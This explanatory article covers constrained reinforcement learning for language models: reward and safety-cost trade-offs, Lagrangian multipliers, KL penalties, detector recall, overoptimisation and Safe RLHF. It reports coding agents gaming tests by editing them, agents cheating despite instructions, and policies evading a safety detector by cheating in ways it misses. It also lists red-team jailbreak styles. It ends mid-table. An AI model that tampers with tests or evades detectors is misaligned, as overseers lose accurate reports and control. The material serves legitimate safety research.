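# Constrained reinforcement learning for balancing safety penalties and task quality

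## The two signals in training: task quality and safety

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a model to do as well as possible on one measure while keeping a second measure under a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a number for it (the reward), and shifts towards outputs that earn higher rewards. The constrained version adds a second number (the cost), which counts against the output. For language models, the reward usually stands for how well the model did the task, and the cost for how harmful or dishonest the output was. This kind of problem is formally called a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), a sequential decision problem with one reward to maximise and one or more expected costs to keep under limits.

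### A coding agent and its tests

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a small case in which Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, works on programming-contest problems. The model receives a problem and a file of tests, writes a solution, sees the test results, and tries again, for at most three turns. In one version, it may edit both its solution and the tests, so it can pass by fixing its code or by rewriting the test that exposes the bug. The researchers wanted plenty of cheating to study, so they instructed the model to pass by any means necessary.

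The model being trained is the *policy*, which defines a probability distribution over possible *responses* to any prompt. Here, a response is a whole attempt, including the code and any edited tests. The reward R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they fail. It is a *quality proxy*, a score that stands in for how well the policy did the task. Jiang and colleagues checked whether the program was correct by running 12 hidden tests per problem. Their *safety detector* is a set of small classifiers applied to the model's internal activations while it writes. The detector returns a *cost* ψ between 0 (looks honest) and 1 (looks like tampering or some other shortcut). Training maximises R − λψ, where the *penalty weight* λ sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels.

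MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even while referring to them in their reasoning. Cheating rates also differ widely between current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a cheating benchmark that covers 20 models. In December 2026, it showed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026).

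### Reward models and policy updates

Code comes with tests. A summary or a piece of advice does not, and for those the usual source of reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the standard pipeline. The starting model writes two responses to each prompt, and a person marks the better one. These *preference pairs* train a *reward model*, a language model with an extra output that returns a single score R(x, y) for response y to prompt x. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

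$$P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0)\big)}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, and the policy is then trained on its scores. These scores are rough. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that human annotators typically agree 60 to 75% of the time, and their reward models were about as accurate on held-out pairs.

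A policy-gradient method turns scores into changes in the policy. It samples responses, raises the probability of those that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard choice for RLHF, a second network estimates what to expect on each prompt, and the algorithm limits how much a response's probability can gain or lose in one update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of work on mathematical reasoning at the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

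$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Training makes a response more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. Jiang and colleagues used GRPO with eight attempts per problem. Suppose three attempts pass by tampering, one passes honestly and four fail honestly, and the detector returns exactly 1 for tampering and 0 otherwise. The table gives the reward R − λψ, with the group-relative score in brackets.

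| Attempt | Number | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes by tampering | 3 | 1 (+1.0) | 0.5 (+0.5) | −1 (−1.1) |
| Passes honestly | 1 | 1 (+1.0) | 1 (+2.0) | 1 (+1.9) |
| Fails honestly | 4 | 0 (−1.0) | 0 (−0.9) | 0 (+0.4) |

With no penalty, the update reinforces tampering as much as honest success. At λ = 0.5, training makes tampering more common even though the detector catches every case, because tampering still scores higher than an honest failure after the penalty. Only λ = 2 reverses the sign and makes tampering less common, so a perfect detector is not enough if the weight is too small. At λ = 2, honest failures also get a small push upwards, but only because the rest of the group did worse.

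Most runs subtract one more term. The *KL penalty* charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as, π₀:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give some response, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, and at β = 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The strength β varies widely in practice. Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001, while Coste and colleagues used values as high as 0.2 in some runs. A KL penalty can't replace a safety detector because it depends only on distance, so it penalizes a policy equally for becoming more honest or less honest by the same amount.

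### How good is the detector?

Two rates describe a detector at a given setting. *Recall* is the share of truly bad responses that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of good responses that it flags by mistake. Jiang and colleagues tested theirs on 40,552 attempts at problems it had not trained on, of which 7,944 contained a shortcut. A version that adds simple features of the finished files to the activations reached 99% recall at a 1% false positive rate. Applied to the whole pool, those rates give roughly these counts:

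| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 7,865 | 79 | 7,944 |
| No shortcut | 326 | 32,282 | 32,608 |

The 79 are *missed harms*. About 4% of the flags are false alarms, but that share depends on how common cheating is. Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in only about 1% of attempts when the prompt was neutral and the model could not edit the tests. At that rate, in a pool of the same size, the same detector would flag about 400 cheats and about 400 honest attempts, so about half its alarms would be false.

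Both rates also depend on knowing which responses were truly bad. Here a judge model, GPT-5.4, supplied most of the labels, and a second model and a human audit of 305 attempts largely agreed with them. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants exploits in the tasks so that a program can detect when they are used. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) revised its cheating monitor several times to cut false positives. The monitor may still miss cases, so AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

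A detector usually returns a continuous score, and its user picks the *flagging cut-off*, the score above which a response counts as unsafe. Lowering the cut-off raises both recall and the false positive rate. The AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, summarises a detector's performance over all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. If two unsafe responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and two safe ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the unsafe response scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

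Jiang and colleagues computed the AUC separately for each problem and then averaged, so that a detector could not raise its score by learning which problems the model tends to cheat on. Their detector reached an average AUC of 0.997. When they trained detectors to recognise only shortcuts that had passed the visible tests, the AUC for recognising attempted shortcuts fell to between 0.13 and 0.65 on problems with editable tests. Most of those detectors ranked attempts worse than chance, because their training data included failed tampering as examples of good behaviour.

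The cut-off is easy to confuse with the *cost limit* d, the largest average cost that the constraint allows. The cut-off applies to one response. The limit applies to the policy's whole output, and it tolerates some flagged responses as long as there are few enough of them. Say that each flagged response costs 1, each passed response costs 0, and d = 0.02, so that the detector may flag at most two responses in a hundred. If a share p of the responses are truly bad, the average cost is

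$$\text{recall} \times p + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - p)$$

With the detector above, an average cost of 0.02 corresponds to about 1% bad responses. If recall drops to 10% on the kind of cheating the policy now uses most, and the false positive rate stays the same, a policy with about 11% bad responses can have the same average cost and so meet the same constraint.

### Overoptimisation

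Recall can drop in this way because training selects for whatever the scores get wrong. On the reward side the effect has had a name and a measurement for some years. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the name *overoptimisation* to the stage at which pushing a proxy score further up lowers the true quality that it stands for. Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every step of a run, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model of six billion parameters play the human. This "gold" model labelled the preference pairs, much smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and policies trained against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while and then fell. Writing s for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that under reinforcement learning the gold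 score followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(s) = s\,(a - b \log s)$$

with constants a and b that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks where log s = a/b − 1. Larger proxies had a smaller b and so a later, higher peak, and more preference data helped too.

Part of the gap between the two scores is noise. If the proxy is the true score plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then selecting for one extra point of proxy score raises the true score by half a point on average. Under that model the true score never falls, but in the experiments it did, so there must be another cause. Wolf and colleagues describe the most likely one. As the policy changes, it writes responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the scores for those responses can be badly wrong.

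The KL penalty was meant to limit overoptimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance from the initial policy, although they caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Coste and colleagues had more success combining the penalty with an ensemble of reward models. When a quarter of the preference labels were deliberately wrong, avoiding overoptimisation with a single reward model required β = 0.2 and clearly reduced quality. With five reward models, and the policy given only the lowest of their scores, β = 0.01 was enough and there was almost no loss of quality. Wolf and colleagues instead collected fresh preferences on the policy's latest outputs and retrained the reward model, repeating this four times. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but a small amount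 remained after the fourth.

The newest result concerns how much extra data buys. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model of the problem, the best achievable gain in true reward grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

up to constants, where K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend and M is the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy. Past K ≈ log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more true reward and risks losing some. To double the distance that a policy can usefully travel, one has to square the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000. Experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted dependence on M closely, although for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm did about as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from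 a fixed model, however, and trained no policy. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses up far more KL divergence than selection does for the same gain, so the shape of the law may well carry over to training runs while the numerical budget does not.

A safety detector is also a learned score, with its own errors on unfamiliar responses, and constrained training pushes the policy towards low detector scores just as hard as towards high reward. The two scores conflict wherever cheating is the easiest way to pass the tests. The policy can satisfy both by solving the problem or by cheating in a way the detector doesn't recognise, so the scores alone don't show which of these the trained model does.

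## Stating the trade-off as a constrained decision problem

Jiang and colleagues subtracted λψ from the reward, which fixed the penalty for each alarm and let training determine how many alarms there would be. In a constrained MDP, the designer instead fixes the average cost, and the penalty for each alarm follows from it.

### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

The usual reference for constrained MDPs is Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies the textbook's definition to language models. Besides a reward and limited costs, a constrained MDP has states, actions, and rules for how an action leads from one state to the next. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word).

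An agent that works over several turns can run up costs on each of them. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *e-COP*, treat episodes with a fixed number of steps H and limit the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} C(s_h, a_h)\right] \le d$$

Here C is the cost of taking action a in state s. If each flagged turn of a three-turn coding agent has a cost of 1, d = 0.06 allows an average of six flagged turns per hundred episodes. The best policy generally depends on how many turns remain. For example, an agent may gain most from cheating on its last turn, when it has no later turn for an honest attempt.

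If the scores apply only to the finished text, the whole response can count as a single action. This gives the single-turn form, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, brought into language-model training. With the KL penalty included, it reads

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d$$

where the averages run over the training prompts x and the policy's responses y. The *Lagrangian* combines the objective and the limit in one expression:

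$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L over policies is ordinary training on the penalised reward R − λC. The maximum of L at each λ is the *dual function*. It is never lower than the best value a policy can reach within the limit, because for such a policy the bracket is zero or negative, so the last term does not reduce L. The *dual problem* is to find the multiplier λ* that minimises this upper bound. Under *strong duality*, the lowest bound equals the best value within the limit.

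### Two responses, one limit

Suppose there is one prompt and two possible responses. Response A has quality 4 and cost 0. Response B has quality 10 and cost 1. The limit on average cost is d = 0.2, and for now there is no KL penalty. A policy that chooses B with probability p has an average quality of 4 + 6p and an average cost of p. The highest average quality within the limit is 5.2, at p = 0.2.

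| λ | Penalised score of A | Penalised score of B | Best policy | Its cost | Upper bound on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Always B | 1 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | Any mixture | 0 to 1 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | Always A | 0 | 5.4 |

The bound is lowest at λ* = 6, where it equals 5.2, so strong duality holds. The multiplier is the gain in average quality per unit increase in the cost limit d. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.21 allows B one more time in every hundred and raises average quality by 0.06, six times the increase in d.

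A limit that doesn't restrict the policy has a multiplier of zero. If d were 1.5, the policy could always play B, and raising the limit further would gain nothing. The *complementary slackness* condition at the optimum is λ*(E[C] − d) = 0, so either the average cost equals the limit or the multiplier is zero.

However, both d and λ refer to the measured cost. If B is harmful and the detector flags only half of its uses, B's measured cost is 0.5. The policy can then play B 40% of the time, and λ* rises to 12. If the detector flags only 15%, the policy can play B every time at a measured cost of 0.15, so the limit no longer binds and λ* = 0. A multiplier near zero can therefore mean that the policy is harmless or that the detector misses most of the harm.

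### When the best policy is random

At λ = 6, always playing B and the 20% mixture have the same penalised reward, even though always playing B reaches five times the limit. Just below 6, the best policy always plays B, and just above 6 it never does. Therefore, no fixed weight singles out the right policy, even if the designer knows λ* exactly.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same difficulty in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place. Choosing between the two available moves by a fair coin toss at every step solves the task. The ideal multipliers are both 1, and at those values every policy earns the same penalised reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the constrained optimum always maximises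 the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies may maximise it too. They expect such ties to be common because a constrained decision problem often needs a random policy, while an unconstrained one always has a deterministic optimal policy.

A policy usually needs very little randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with K limits on long-run average cost and finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a matching result for problems that discount future rewards.

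In the single-turn form, each prompt is a state, so with one limit only one prompt needs a random choice between responses. If every prompt offers a safe response and a higher-cost one, the optimal policy can be found by ranking prompts by the quality gained per unit of cost, then choosing the higher-cost response from the top of the list down until the limit is reached. The ratio for the last prompt is λ*. With thousands of varied prompts, a fixed weight close to λ* will usually give a cost close to the limit.

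The trouble returns when many prompts share the same ratio, which is a real possibility for a coding agent like the one that Jiang and colleagues trained. On every problem that the agent can't solve honestly, tampering gains one unit of reward for about one unit of cost. Raising the weight from slightly below 1 to slightly above 1 therefore stops tampering from being the best choice on all those problems at once.

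### Convex in behaviour, non-convex in weights

Strong duality is guaranteed for convex problems under a mild extra condition, but a constrained MDP is not convex in the policy's step-by-step probabilities. For example, an agent might earn 1 only if it makes a certain move on both of two turns. If it makes the move with probability p each time, it earns p² on average. At p = 1/2 it earns 1/4, which is less than 1/2, the average of its rewards at p = 0 and p = 1. An agent that tosses one coin before the first turn to decide whether to make the move on both turns or neither earns 1/2 on average.

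Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) use this second kind of mixing in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. For any two policies, there is a third whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so the constrained MDP becomes a linear program over a convex set. Strong duality follows if the rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below every limit (*Slater's condition*).

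The difficulty returns when the policy is a neural network, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the single-turn Lagrangian with a KL penalty is concave over all possible response distributions but non-concave in the network's parameters. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small if the network can closely approximate every policy. An error of ε in the action probabilities changes the occupancy measure by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That result concerns the best policy the network could represent, which training may fail to find.

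### What the KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, the best policy for a fixed λ has an explicit formula, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use to compute the dual function directly:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,[R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)]/\beta}\;\pi_0(y \mid x)$$

In the two-response example, if the starting model plays A and B equally often, the odds of B against A are exp((6 − λ)/β). A cost of 0.2 means odds of one to four, which requires λ = 6 + β ln 4, so λ is 7.39 at β = 1 and 6.14 at β = 0.1. The multiplier must exceed 6 because the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards playing B half the time. The next table gives the average cost at several multipliers.

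| λ | No KL penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 6 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6.14 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 7.39 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The cost now falls smoothly as λ rises, and each λ has a single best policy. Huang and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the optimal pair of policy and multiplier is unique, so a designer who knew the optimal multiplier λ* could fix λ at that value and train once.

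How smoothly the policy changes with λ depends on β, though. At β = 0.1, lowering λ from 6.14 to 6.04 doubles the cost to 0.40. At β = 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used, the policy goes from almost always playing B to almost never playing it as λ rises from 5.999 to 6.001. A weak KL penalty therefore removes the tie in theory, but in practice the policy still switches abruptly, which matters for any method that adjusts λ during training.

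### Averages, prompts and single responses

A limit on the average is one of several possible limits. If d is zero or more, each row below is stricter than the one above it.

| What the limit covers | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts together | Average cost over prompts and responses ≤ d | High costs on some prompts, if others have low ones |
| Each prompt | Average cost over responses to x ≤ d, for every x | Some costly responses to any prompt |
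| Each response | C(x, y) ≤ 0 for everything the policy can write | No response with a positive measured cost |

Dai and colleagues began with the strictest version of the constraint, which every possible response must satisfy. They found it hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average instead. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the same change. The strict version is almost impossible to meet exactly because a neural network gives some probability to nearly every string of text.

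The average version has a weakness that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. The cost model of Dai and colleagues gives harmful responses positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. In Peng and colleagues' example, a policy's response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its response to another has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

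They found the same thing in a real model, whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe by the same cost model. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. In another experiment, they trained Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF. Its average cost was −6.92, yet 23% of its responses had costs above zero.

Setting the cost to 1 for a flagged response and 0 for any other removes negative costs, but low costs on some prompts can still offset high costs on others. Suppose 2% of prompts are dangerous, and a flagged full answer to one of them gains 6 points of quality, while a flagged response to any other prompt gains only 1. If the average cost is limited to d = 0.02, the best policy answers every dangerous prompt in full and gives no flagged responses to other prompts, because flagged responses gain the most on dangerous prompts. Applying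 the limit to each prompt separately would allow full answers in at most 2% of responses to each dangerous prompt. The gains in this example are plausible for a reward model trained on helpfulness alone. Dai and colleagues give the example of a question about how to become a serial killer, where the detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness than the refusal.

Limits on each prompt are harder to enforce because each limit needs its own multiplier, and a prompt that first appears after training has none. Peng and colleagues instead set every negative cost to zero and penalised the resulting average. That average is zero only if every response has a cost of zero or less, so safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones. The results below come from the same cost model used in training, and the change in helpfulness is relative to the model before this stage.

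| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Responses at or below zero | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | Peng and colleagues | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Peng and colleagues | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

The new method scored better in every column, though neither model met the condition on every response. GPT-4, as an outside judge, also preferred the new method but rated only 72% and 69% of its responses safe. Most of the prompts in the GPT-4 evaluation came from other datasets, so the lower figures may reflect harder prompts, a stricter judge or errors in the cost model that training had exploited.

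The strict version also loses the guarantee of strong duality. Slater's condition fails because no policy can have an average cost below zero once every negative cost counts as zero. In the two-response example with β = 1, no finite λ removes B completely. Reducing B to one response in a thousand requires λ = 12.9, and reducing it to one in ten thousand requires λ = 15.2.

Some newer work limits the distribution of costs, a middle course between limiting the average and limiting every response. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits the share of cases whose cost exceeds a threshold. It shows that if costs can't be negative, an average of at most μ still allows any share of cases below μ/τ to exceed a threshold τ. With an average of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.1, nearly a fifth of cases can exceed the threshold. If each cost is either 0 or 1, the two kinds of limit are equivalent,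 because the average is the share of flagged responses. The paper's method is for supervised fine-tuning and applies the limit to how much worse the model becomes on a set of safety examples.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. Its condition, *first-order stochastic dominance*, requires the new policy to exceed each possible cost level no more often than the reference does. This covers rare, severe cases that an average can hide, but the condition is weaker when the reference policy is less safe.

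Agents that act over many steps face a related problem, since an average limit lets good runs offset bad ones. Suppose half of all tasks turn out to be easy and half hard, and the agent is allowed to cheat in at most half of its runs on average. The best plan may be to cheat on all the hard tasks and none of the easy ones. If the same limit were reapplied after a task turned out to be hard, the agent could cheat on only half of the hard tasks. The plan therefore violates *Bellman's principle of optimality*, under which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any point the plan has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that limits on expected frequencies can make the only optimal plan one that violates this principle, while limits on each actual run do not.

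### Constraint or weighted sum?

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against replacing a limit with a chosen weight λ when the limit is a firm requirement. A designer could make this replacement if every constrained problem has a matching λ.

Their practical argument is that a weight does not directly specify the result. In the two-response example, a new reward model with scores twice as large would change λ* from 6 to 12 but leave d at 0.2. Moskovitz and colleagues add that the best weights for combining several reward models depend on how long training lasts. Finding a weight therefore requires repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues describe a task that required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero. A search over penalty weights took seven runs, while a constrained method took one.

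In another test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. When the same 20 numbers were used as step sizes for adjusting a multiplier, 15 of them hit it. Accuracy was 84% with the adjusted multiplier and 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. Both tests are far simpler than reinforcement learning on a language model.

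They also argue that a stated limit improves accountability, because anyone can check whether the trained model meets it, and loosening it visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight also loosens the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

For language models, their mathematical argument is weaker than the practical ones. Their example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x under a limit. Every penalty weight below 1 breaks the limit, every weight above 1 pushes sin x to zero, and no weight gives the constrained solution. Reinforcement learning differs because a policy can mix behaviours. Paternain and colleagues conclude that, over all policies, weights and limits give the same trade-off curve. A single network may not be able to produce every mixture, so gaps can remain.

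Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. They argue that a penalised model may fail on new data just as easily. They accept, though, that a penalty may work better than a limit for a soft preference or a proxy with no clear threshold. This matters for safety detectors, which are also proxies, because the harm behind a given average score changes with the detector's recall.

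A constraint also provides no reward for staying below the limit. If B in the two-response example had a quality of 4.1 instead of 10, the constrained optimum would still choose B 20% of the time, for a total gain of 0.02. A fixed penalty of 6 would rule B out. A designer could see from the low multiplier (λ* = 0.1) that allowing B adds little quality, and could tighten the limit at almost no loss, provided that the detector was still catching B.

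## Training separate models of quality and harm

A cost limit restricts whatever the safety detector measures, which depends on the detector's labels and training. Many later papers on chat models take their detector, or the method for training it, from Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues, who developed Safe RLHF, collected separate human labels for helpfulness and harm on the same responses. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a *cost model* on the harm labels, then maximised the reward score under a limit on the cost score.

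### Two sets of labels for the same responses

In standard RLHF, annotators give one overall preference. An annotator choosing between the detailed plan and the refusal on the question about becoming a serial killer has to decide how much weight to give safety relative to quality, and different annotators will decide differently. The reward model then learns a mixture of safety and quality in proportions that nobody chose.

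Dai and colleagues split the judgement into two stages, following the labelling scheme of *BeaverTails* (2023). In the first stage, an annotator reads a prompt with one response and checks the exchange against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. The response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. In the second stage, the annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and ranks them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so the serial-killer plan ranks higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

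Annotators agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers also checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% of the labels. When annotators gave a single preference, the researchers agreed with less than 80% of the labels. Asking separate questions improved agreement, but annotators still disagreed on about a third of the judgements, so both models learned from noisy data.

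Each prompt had three to six responses, and annotators compared every pair, about 95,000 pairs over three rounds of training. Dai and colleagues estimate that annotation cost around $70,000, on top of about $120,000 for training equipment.

### A cost score with a meaningful zero

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings through the Bradley–Terry formula. If annotators found response $y_w$ more helpful than $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

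$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding the same number to both leaves it unchanged, even if that number varies from prompt to prompt. This doesn't matter for a reward, because the policy only has to choose among responses to the same prompt. But for a constraint, a given cost must represent the same degree of harm on every prompt, and there must be a threshold that separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

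The cost model therefore has a longer loss. Here $y_w$ is the *more harmful* response of the pair, and each response has a label s, which is +1 if it is harmful and −1 if it is harmless:

$$L_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)$$

The first term rewards a correct ranking. The other two are classification terms, which push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret them as comparisons with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. The table shows the loss for the serial-killer example under two sets of scores.

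| Cost of the plan | Cost of the refusal | Ranking term | Classification terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 1.34 |

The ranking term is the same for both rows, but the classification terms penalise the second because it gives a harmless refusal a cost above zero. They also make σ(C) a rough estimate of the probability that an annotator would label the response harmful, so a cost of −3 corresponds to about 5% and a cost of 3 to about 95%.

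To test the design, Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on the first round's harmlessness rankings alone. It ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, little better than guessing, and no cut-off separated safe responses from unsafe ones. With the classification terms, both figures were higher:

| Accuracy on test data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified model |
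|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.8% |

The unified models were trained on data from all three rounds and used for evaluation. Classification accuracies are hard to compare across rounds because the data changed as the policy became safer. About half of the responses in the first round's pairs were safe, compared with 89% in the third. On a test set with the third round's mix, a model that labeled every response safe would be right 89% of the time, while the third cost model's accuracy was 85.9%. That figure doesn't show how many harmful responses the model missed, so recall on harmful responses would have been more useful.

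### The limit and the training objective

Dai and colleagues gave up on limiting the cost of every response and limited the average cost instead, with d = 0 in the first round and d = −3 in the other two.

If every response had a cost of −3, each would have about a 5% chance of a harmful label. But the stricter limit applies only to the average cost, so it still allows safety compensation. If half of a policy's responses had a cost of −9 and the other half had a cost of 3, the policy would meet the limit, even though the cost model rates each response in the second half about 95% likely to be harmful.

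In the training objective, Dai and colleagues included the KL penalty in both signals and divided the result by 1 + λ. Apart from PPO's limits on each update, this amounts to maximising the average of

$$\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{1+\lambda} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Helpfulness and harm each have a weight of 0.5 at λ = 1, while at λ = 9 the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large λ from making the KL penalty (β = 0.1) negligible. Training raises λ when a moving average of the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below, which can make λ oscillate. Another term in the loss continues to train the policy on ordinary instruction data.

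### Three rounds with Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model built on Meta's LLaMA-7B. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers, which made changes easy to see. In each round they sampled responses from the latest policy, had annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then ran the constrained training. They called the three resulting policies Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

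Researchers also attacked the latest policy (*red teaming*) before the second and third rounds, adding 464 attack prompts to the data for the second and 636 for the third. Some successful attacks used role play, asked for the advantages of something harmful, or demanded a fixed format such as a Python program. Others produced partial refusals. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer but then compared knives with guns. Such mixed responses are harder to classify than plain refusals, which may be one reason the cost model's accuracy fell after the first round.

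Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The percentages below are Beaver-v3's expected win rates against Alpaca-7B, calculated with the standard Elo formula.

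| Judge | Helpfulness gain | Expected wins | Harmlessness gain | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
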